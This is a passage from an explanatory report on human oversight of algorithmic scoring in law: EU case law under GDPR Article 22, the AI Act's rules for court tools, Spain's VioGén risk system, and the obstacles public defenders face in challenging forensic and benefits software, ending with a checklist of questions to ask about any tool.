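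EU law can treat a decision as automated even when a human nominally makes it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

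In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, a woman in Germany was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score but kept the weights used to calculate it secret. It also argued that its business customers made the decisions. Those customers generally couldn't explain a score they hadn't calculated, so she could have been left with no explanation from anyone.

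The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. It reasoned that companies could get round Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for someone else's decision.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the result depends on this factual finding about lenders' behaviour. The finding describes how often banks' decisions matched applicants' scores. It doesn't measure how much the scores influenced those decisions, because banks might have refused many of the same applicants without seeing their scores.

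The court's test is at least workable, since no single applicant could prove how many decisions a score had changed. But it might apply to a bank that checks every score carefully and usually agrees, and not to one that overrides a fifth of its scores at random. The ruling also doesn't automatically cover risk scores in criminal cases, because a separate directive with similar restrictions applies to the police.

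### Explanations and trade secrets

Once a score counts as an automated decision, the person affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given equal weight to certain data about her. According to the Austrian court, the information it sent her even suggested that her credit was good.

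The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the company had actually used her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The court suggested the company could tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. Nicholas Bessey needed this kind of explanation to challenge his cut in Nebraska.

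Dun & Bradstreet said its method was a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company in this position must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. This is less generous than an American protective order that lets the defence's own expert read the code, because the person may still have to trust an official's assessment of the information.

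An explanation also doesn't show that a score is accurate. If the company told the customer that she would have passed had she lived at her address longer, she could correct a wrong date, but she still wouldn't know whether people who move house are less likely to pay their phone bills.

### What the EU AI Act requires of court tools

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, regulates the tools themselves. It classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to help judicial authorities research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Under *Recital 61*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, AI may support judges, but a human must still make the final decision. The recital excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments, from the high-risk category.

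Guidance from the European Commission includes among its high-risk examples a tool that groups similar claims by their facts and suggests text for the judge's decision. Software that only transcribes a hearing isn't high-risk, but the Commission says this could change if an AI system then summarises or selects the key arguments. That seems right, because summaries are hard to check.

The Act explicitly mentions automation bias. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires suppliers to provide a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article, argues that this focus on suppliers neglects how a tool's design and setting cause the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. A supplier might try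 to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. Like the warnings required by *Loomis*, this would probably do little to help judges, because even a judge who understands automation bias may not have time to read the file.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for court tools and most other uses that affect people's rights, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court could therefore start using a tool in November 2027 and use it unchanged for more than two and a half years before these duties applied.

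The same regulation weakened the Act's training duty, which already applies. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level.

### VioGén: a score that officers can raise

Spain's VioGén system is a hard test of human oversight, because a wrong score can contribute to a woman's death. Police in most of Spain have used it since 2007 to estimate whether a man will attack his partner or former partner again. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, describes the version then in use. When a woman reported violence, an officer marked 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software added up their weights and assigned one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme".

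The level determines how the police protect her. At the lowest levels they check on her discreetly from time to time, and at the highest they may guard her house, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

Officers could raise the risk level the system assigned but not lower it, and Eticas reports that they left it unchanged in 95% of cases. That figure comes from a 2014 study. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which includes findings by the *New York Times*, reports that officials still gave roughly the same figure a decade later. Eticas concludes that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and delegate their judgement to the system.

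The 95% figure is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because officers can't lower a level they think is too high. Suppose they think the level is too high in five cases out of 100 and too low in another five. Even if they raise every level they think is too low, 95 will stay unchanged. The effect of workload is more worrying. Eticas cites a 2020 observation that officers relied on the automated score more when the pandemic gave them extra work, though it had no data on what this meant for women's protection.

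VioGén makes serious errors. According to The Star, about 8% of the women it rated at negligible risk reported being harmed again, as did 14% of those it rated at low risk. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk.

Those 55 deaths don't show that the score was useless. The two lowest levels covered between 87% and 94% of active cases from 2015 to 2021, so a score unrelated to the danger would have put roughly 85 to 92 of the 98 women there, rather than 55. This comparison is rough because levels change over time and police protection may itself prevent killings. But officers could have raised the level in all 55 cases. To judge their oversight, we would need to know how many of the 55 files contained a warning that the tool missed and an officer should have noticed.

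Police also send the form and the result to judges, who can use them when considering a restraining order. If the system detects a risk of homicide, or children in danger, it attaches an alert recommending further expert assessment. The designers of an earlier version set the thresholds partly to match the number of cases at each level to the resources available for protection. A woman rated "low" might therefore have been rated "medium" if Spain had employed more police. A judge who doesn't know this could easily take "low" to be purely an estimate of danger.

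It is less clear how much weight judges give these scores. Courts in the Basque Country have received results from the region's own 20-question tool since 2010, and *Judging the algorithm* criticises judges' training as insufficient. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* describes judges as torn between their own view of the risk and the level assigned by the police and the algorithm. This shows that judges feel some pressure to follow the score, but not how often they follow it against their own view.

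Outsiders have had little chance to study VioGén. Eticas offered Spain's interior ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but the ministry never accepted. Most of the published research is by people who helped to develop the system. Eticas therefore relied on public records and interviews. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, it says that 80% of the women it interviewed reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their score. The sample wasn't representative, as the audit's summary in the AI Incident Database acknowledges. Still, women who don't know that they were scored "low" can't point out what the score missed.

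### How to tell whether anyone is checking

An override rate is much more useful when researchers compare the overrides with known errors. Suppose reviewers re-examine 1,000 files and find that the tool set the level too low in 100 of them, and that officers raised the level in 50 of the 1,000. The tool's level therefore stood in 95% of cases. If 40 of the 50 raised scores were among the errors, the officers caught 40% of the mistakes and changed few correct scores. If only five were, the officers raised 5% of the wrong scores and 5% of the right ones, no better than choosing files at random. The reviewers should see only what the officer could have known at the time, and not whether the man attacked again, because knowing the outcome would make the warning signs look more obvious than they were.

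Written reasons can help, as long as officials have to give them for accepting a score as well as for overriding it. Otherwise, accepting the score means less paperwork. But a reason on file may not be the real one, as with the American judges who cited risk scores selectively. Having officials record their own view before they see the score is better, because reviewers can then count how often they changed their minds, and in which direction.

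Time spent on each case is a cruder measure. An officer who confirms a level ten seconds after it appears has not compared it with the woman's statement. Taking ten minutes is much weaker evidence that the officer did compare them, since the time may have gone on filling in the form. It is probably most useful to compare the times on quiet and busy days, because checking that stops when the station is busy isn't much of a safeguard.

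Oversight can also fade as people get used to a tool. To measure this, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some decision-makers always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. Such a trial would be hard to run with VioGén because, according to Eticas, researchers consider a control group impossible for legal, ethical and social reasons. A more modest trial could give every woman at least the protection that her VioGén risk level calls for, and vary only whether officers record their own view before or after seeing that level.

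## What stops lawyers from challenging a tool, and what training and resources help?

When an official accepts a wrong score, the person it affects usually needs a lawyer to notice the mistake. Between December 2022 and August 2023, Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people in American public defence about what makes this difficult. Thirteen were public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer, and four were technical or legal specialists who supported the defenders.

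The defenders interviewed said that police, laboratories and software companies revealed too little about how they build and use the tools, that judges and jurors trusted the results too readily, and that experts who could help were hard to find. The interviews can't establish how common each of these obstacles is, because participants were recruited partly through a defence lawyers' mailing list and included no judges, jurors, prosecutors or developers. But defenders see where challenges fail, which is often long before a judge rules.

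### Finding out that software was involved

A lawyer can't challenge a program she doesn't know about. Several interviewees thought police hid their use of facial recognition by disclosing only the witness who later picked out the client's photograph.

A traditional DNA report might give a 1 in 5 billion chance that a random person would have the same profile. A report from mixture software might instead state that the evidence is 5 billion times more probable under one hypothesis than under another. A lawyer who doesn't recognise this wording may not realise that a program produced the number, even if the laboratory has hidden nothing. One defender learned that the local laboratory was adopting such software only because an expert happened to mention it.

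*Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report* (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, 2019) describes a Florida case that shows how late discovery can harm a defendant. Undercover officers bought $50 worth of crack cocaine from a man they knew only as "Midnight" and photographed him with a phone. An analyst ran the photo through a facial recognition program, which returned Willie Allen Lynch and four other men. The program gave Lynch one star and the others none, but nobody knew how reliable the stars were.

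Lynch's defence was that the police had the wrong man, but he learned of the search only when the analyst gave evidence before the trial. After his conviction, he argued that prosecutors should have given him the other men's photographs. An appeals court rejected this argument in 2018, partly because he couldn't show that any of the men looked like him, which was very hard to do without the photographs.

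Sometimes the records don't exist. One defender said local police only had to keep the first eight results of a facial recognition search that could return about 200. Another interviewee asked a software company for its bug reports and found there were none.

Asking a laboratory for help can also harm the defence. Interviewees said that laboratories generally ran DNA programs with the prosecution's hypotheses. A defence lawyer might ask how the result would change if one of the contributors was the defendant's brother. But some laboratories told prosecutors about such requests, and even asked their permission, which gave away the defence's strategy. Hiring an independent expert avoids this, if the software company cooperates. One interviewee had seen confidentiality agreements that, read strictly, would have stopped an expert who found a fault from telling the court without the company's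 consent.

### Sceptics and experts

Interviewees thought judges and jurors trusted software because a machine has no feelings and so seems objective. They also thought judges extended their trust in ordinary DNA analysis to mixture software. Scientists broadly agree that the ordinary method works on a large, clean sample from one person, but they still dispute how well software handles a trace from several people. A judge who has often admitted DNA evidence may not notice that the reliability of mixture software is a separate question.

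Some of the explanations had nothing to do with technology. One defender worked where judges depend on reappointment, and thought a judge who rejected a police tool might lose her job, a problem that a statistics course for lawyers wouldn't solve.

These are one side's explanations for its own defeats, and the experiments with mock jurors support them only in part.

The shortage of experts is easier to verify. All the public defenders in the study considered an expert witness crucial, but many people who understand forensic software work for the companies that sell it or the government laboratories that use it. The few independent specialists had more work than they could handle. In one jurisdiction, the court didn't pay experts until the end of a case. One defender welcomed a new law that let lawyers request money for an expert without the prosecutor present. Previously, lawyers had to reveal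 in front of the prosecutor what weakness they hoped to expose before they had the money to investigate it.

Some better-funded offices employ their own experts. One defender said having them made a "night and day" difference, because colleagues could get almost instant feedback on an idea. Other offices rely on a lawyer who understands enough of the technology to translate between analysts and the rest of the office. One defender was doing this on top of their regular job while trying to get the office to create a position for it.

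### When the evidence disappears

Several interviewees said that when a lawyer overcame these obstacles and a judge granted her access to the program or a hearing on its reliability, prosecutors or companies tended to withdraw the software evidence, or prosecutors offered the client a better plea deal. The lawyer has to do what is best for her client, so she will often accept the deal. In the New York case about the city's own DNA program, prosecutors also withdrew their evidence, but by then an expert had examined the code.

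An earlier withdrawal means that no expert writes a report and no judge makes a ruling, so the next defendant's lawyer has to start again. Some interviewees had mixed feelings about outcomes that were clearly good for their clients, because they had lost a chance to learn something that would help future clients.

Withdrawals can also make a program's record in court look better than it should. Suppose defendants challenge a program in 50 cases, and judges would exclude its results in ten if they ruled in every case. Prosecutors can often see that a hearing is going badly, so they withdraw the evidence in eight of those ten. Judges rule in the other 42 cases and admit the results in 40, or 95%. Without the withdrawals, the figure would have been 80%.

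Prosecutors can have innocent reasons to withdraw evidence. They may have enough other evidence, or not want to delay a trial for months over one laboratory report. A single withdrawal therefore proves little about the software, but a pattern would be informative. Defenders could look for one by recording the program, its version and what the judge had just ordered each time evidence is withdrawn.

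Richardson and colleagues describe CAPstat, a public database of complaints against New York police officers, which is a precedent for this kind of record. The Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants in the city, built it from lawsuits, news reports and similar sources because state law generally kept officers' disciplinary histories secret. Such a database takes a lot of time and money to keep accurate, as would a list of withdrawn evidence.

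### Too many clients

Public defenders often lack the time to take a challenge as far as a hearing. Brink, Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *California Public Defense Workloads and Staffing* that California's defender offices typically had 20–45% fewer lawyers than local prosecutors' offices. Part of that gap is reasonable, because prosecutors also handle cases in which the defendant has hired a lawyer. But none of the 33 offices that supplied verified staffing figures met the recommended standard for investigators, paralegals and other support staff. Lawyers told the researchers that they often couldn't finish reviewing the prosecution's disclosure. They may therefore miss any mention of the software.

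Other recent figures suggest that the problem extends beyond a few offices. Pennsylvania has 850 public defenders but needs 1,200 to handle a typical year's cases (Montgomery, 2026, *With fewer public defenders, indigent defendants pay the price in Pennsylvania*). In California counties that have privatised public defence, a report found caseloads three times the most basic standards (Rubin, 2026, *CA's privatized public defense leads to caseloads 3x the most basic standards*). On 1 December 2026, the Los Angeles County Public Defender, the country's largest public defence agency, announced that it would turn away potentially hundreds of people charged with minor crimes in Long Beach over three months. It had too few staff to represent them properly (Chien, 2026, *L.A. Public Defender, Overburdened, Will Refuse Some New Cases*).

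Washington State's Supreme Court has gone further than most in trying to reduce public defenders' caseloads. Washington State Bar News' *Public Defense Crisis is an Opportunity for Change* (2026) explains that the old limit was 150 felony cases per lawyer per year. Since January 2026, the court has required a move to a limit of 47 felony credits or 120 misdemeanour credits "as soon as reasonably possible".

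A lawyer who works 1,800 hours a year has 12 hours per felony under the old limit and about 38 hours per credit under the new one. If learning about a DNA program, finding an expert and arguing for access to the code took 60 hours, it would use all the time she has for five clients under the old limit. Even with a free expert, she might reasonably decide not to spend those hours.

Software could save defenders some time. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current or former public defenders and one investigator about using AI in their own work. Sixteen of the 17 wanted help with evidence, such as transcribing recordings or finding the moment in a long video when an officer reads a suspect his rights. One had a case with more than 100,000 records, many of them duplicates.

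Even so, 59% had never used AI professionally. Cost, office policies, confidentiality and poor results all put them off. Prosecutors sometimes hand over sensitive material only if the defence agrees not to put it into an AI system, so a defender with hours of recordings may be unable to transcribe them with software. All the interviewees said that a person must check the output, but one worried that lawyers short of time would accept it without checking. An office that adopted AI to free up time for scrutinising the prosecution's software could then fail to check either that software or its own.

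### Guides, registers and colleagues

The easiest obstacle to remove is probably that lawyers don't know a tool exists. *Poverty Lawgorithms* (Gilman, 2020), a guide for lawyers who represent poor people in civil cases, covers areas such as housing, benefits, debt and family law. It reports an informal national survey of legal services staff in which no respondents believed that benefits applications involved automated systems or AI "very frequently", and 45% weren't sure whether their clients faced automated decisions at all. Gilman points out that every state uses automated systems to determine eligibility for benefits. Some respondents may have thought the question was about more advanced technology than a benefits calculator, but the same misunderstanding would lead a lawyer to overlook such a calculator in a case.

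According to the guide, lawyers don't need to learn to code. They already master the health effects of lead paint when a housing case requires it, and a case about software is no harder. Gilman suggests using freedom of information requests to find out where agencies use algorithms, and watching what governments buy. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, has compiled a public register of automated tools in government. Such a register saves lawyers from repeating the same requests, although it can list only the tools that someone has found.

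Other resources help lawyers who know about a tool but don't know what to ask for. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) has published a guide to facial recognition for defence lawyers. NACDL's *Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a comment to the committee drafting that rule, asks for disclosure about every step of a facial recognition search, from the choice and editing of the photograph to the final human review. A request this detailed is much more useful than a general one about the software, because the algorithm's test results won't show errors made in editing the photograph.

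Lawyers at NACDL's Fourth Amendment Center also work on individual cases. A growing number involve forensic genetic genealogy, in which investigators upload a suspect's DNA profile to family history websites to look for relatives. Private companies prepare the profiles by methods that even the police often don't know. NACDL cites the case of an innocent man who spent three years in custody after a false identification. A public defender might encounter this technique once in a career, so it makes sense for a specialist to handle it.

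For benefits cases, the nearest equivalent is the *Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub*, which the non-profit Upturn built with Legal Aid of Arkansas and the National Health Law Program. It is meant to help advocates decide when the technology is the problem and when it is a distraction from a bad policy. The hub's *Case Study Library* describes earlier disputes and gives contact details for the advocates involved. The contact details may be the most useful part, because Jin and Salehi's interviewees also learned a lot from colleagues elsewhere. Kevin De Liban, who worked on the hub and on the Arkansas home care lawsuits, has since founded TechTonic Justice, which works on AI's effects on people with low incomes.

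Guides to challenging automated tools can go out of date, so it helps to check when one was written. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, held workshops for lawyers and technical experts who had fought cases over these tools, and its reports on the workshops date from 2018 and 2019. Data & Society, the institute that published Gilman's guide, now keeps it on an archived version of its website, and the guide still describes a Washington State proposal as under consideration. The reports and the guide are still useful for deciding what to ask, but a lawyer would need to look up the current law.

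Campaigns to change the law address the cost of challenges more directly. JUSTICE, for example, gave the UK Parliament a briefing on computer evidence. If the law changed so that the prosecution had to show that its software was reliable, the defence could spend less on showing that it wasn't. The briefing won't help a lawyer find a fault in a program, though.

### What lawyers and judges learn

American lawyers have a professional duty to be competent, and guidance on that duty increasingly covers technology. Cheong and colleagues summarise Formal Opinion 512, in which the American Bar Association tells lawyers to understand the risks of generative AI, verify its output and supervise how others use it. The opinion addresses the tools lawyers use themselves, so a lawyer could comply by never using generative AI and still not realise that a program produced the DNA report in her client's file.

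Lawyers also have to take courses to keep their licences, and more of these courses now cover generative AI. One defender told Cheong and colleagues that many were unhelpful because they dwelt on what could go wrong and offered little a lawyer could apply. This is only one person's complaint, but it fits with defenders in both studies wanting help with a particular case.

Law school clinics, where students work on real cases under supervision, are closer to that. Of the six law professors Cheong and colleagues interviewed, five supervised students in public defenders' offices. Some worried that students who relied on AI would never learn to talk to clients or think quickly. Clinics could teach students to question software by giving them a real laboratory report and asking which parts came from a program, which from an analyst, and what they would request next.

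After a court found Idaho's disability budget formula unconstitutional, the state agreed in a settlement to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers to train others across Idaho in handling appeals, according to Richardson and colleagues. It also agreed to pay the lawyers who took those appeals.

Judges may need training on the tools they already use. *Breaking open the “black box”* (Sawyer, 2018) reports a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges said they were "very familiar" with their risk assessment tool, while 22% said they were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. The survey is old. It also relied on judges' ratings of their own familiarity, so the share who could have explained a score might have been even smaller.

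Sawyer also gives an example of what judges should know about a tool. The law professors Megan Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin partly reconstructed the COMPAS score for violent reoffending and estimated that about 60% of it was attributable to age. On average, 18-year-olds scored twice as high as 40-year-olds. Youth increases the risk of reoffending, but courts often also treat it as a reason to blame someone less. A judge who sees only "high risk" may take the label as a sign of bad character and punish a teenager more severely, largely for being young. Courts could alert judges to this with a one-sentence note next to the score, but the warnings Wisconsin requires don't include how much age counts.

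Judges have plenty of general guidance. The newest edition of the federal manual on scientific evidence has a chapter on AI, and the National Center for State Courts publishes material for state judges. UNESCO's guidelines for courts mainly concern the judiciary's own use of AI. But a judge has little reason to consult guidance on error rates if the defence never objects to the evidence. Training for judges therefore probably works best where defenders have the time and money to raise the issue.

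### Does shared knowledge change outcomes?

In April 2017, according to Richardson and colleagues' report, the group Disability Rights Oregon sued over sudden cuts to people's home care. It discovered that the state had built a 30% reduction in everyone's hours into its assessment tool. Plaintiffs in Idaho had already won their case, and Oregon had no legal justification for the cut, so the state quickly accepted an order restoring the hours. The Oregon plaintiffs apparently benefited from the Idaho lawyers' years of work. Their case was also easy, since the cut was deliberate and affected everyone.

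The other case involved a young person in Washington, DC, who had pleaded guilty to robbery partly because he was promised probation. He behaved perfectly before sentencing, but a risk assessment called SAVRY then rated him a high risk for violence, and probation was no longer an option. His public defenders investigated the tool and found only two studies validating it: an unpublished master's thesis and a study more than two decades old. They also objected to risk factors such as the number of police contacts, which partly reflects how heavily the police patrol a neighbourhood.

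The judge refused to use SAVRY, but only in that case. He later moved to another court under the normal rotation, and his successors kept ordering the assessment over defence objections. These judges said they had the same underlying information as the assessor and could weigh the result appropriately. Every defender in the city had access to the research on SAVRY's weaknesses, but it made little difference once the judge had changed.

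Oregon's officials faced a federal court's earlier ruling against a similar system, while later judges in Washington could treat their colleague's decision as a one-off. This suggests a guide or training course is worth more when it helps lawyers win rulings that other courts will follow. It may also explain why Richardson and colleagues recommend judging litigation by whether it changes how an agency works, not only by whether it stops one tool.

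Researchers could test whether a training course works by giving it to a random half of an office's lawyers, then asking all the lawyers to review case files with planted problems, such as a DNA result for a mixture more complicated than any the laboratory had tested. A survey of whether lawyers enjoyed the course wouldn't show this. The files should also include some sound results, because a course that taught lawyers to attack everything would waste their clients' limited resources. If the trained lawyers found more of the problems than the others but raised no more objections in their real cases, the remaining obstacle would probably be time or money.

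### Questions to ask about any tool

In its comment, NACDL would have lawyers question even a digital thermometer, asking how it was calibrated, whether moisture affects it and what its makers intended it for. The list below adapts that approach to the tools used in courts and benefits offices, and adds problems that defenders described to researchers. The early questions are generally the easiest to answer.

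1. Did software contribute to this result, or to the lead that came before it? A report may not name the program, so the lawyer should ask in writing.
2. Which program and version was it, and what did its makers design it to do?
3. What information went into it, and is that information right? The client can often help with this, for example by spotting a conviction that isn't hers.
4. What did the operator choose, such as the photograph, the number of DNA contributors or the hypotheses? How would other reasonable choices change the result?
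5. What else did the program return? The other candidates in a facial recognition search may matter as much as the one the police picked.
6. Does the calculation follow the law? This matters most for benefits and debts, where a program can work exactly as intended and still apply the wrong rule.
7. Who could have rejected the result, and what else did that person look at?
8. Who tested the program on cases like this one, and how often did it err in each direction? Testing by the agency or the supplier alone is a reason to ask for more.
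9. What faults do the supplier and the users know about, and where do they record them?

An Australian with irregular earnings could have used her payslips to show what was wrong with a Robodebt calculation, without an expert or access to the software. Seema Misra's lawyers had no such simple way to show an error, and in a case like hers the questions help only if a judge is willing to insist on answers. Specific questions make it easier to persuade the judge, because a lawyer who can name the missing test or error log can better explain why she needs it.
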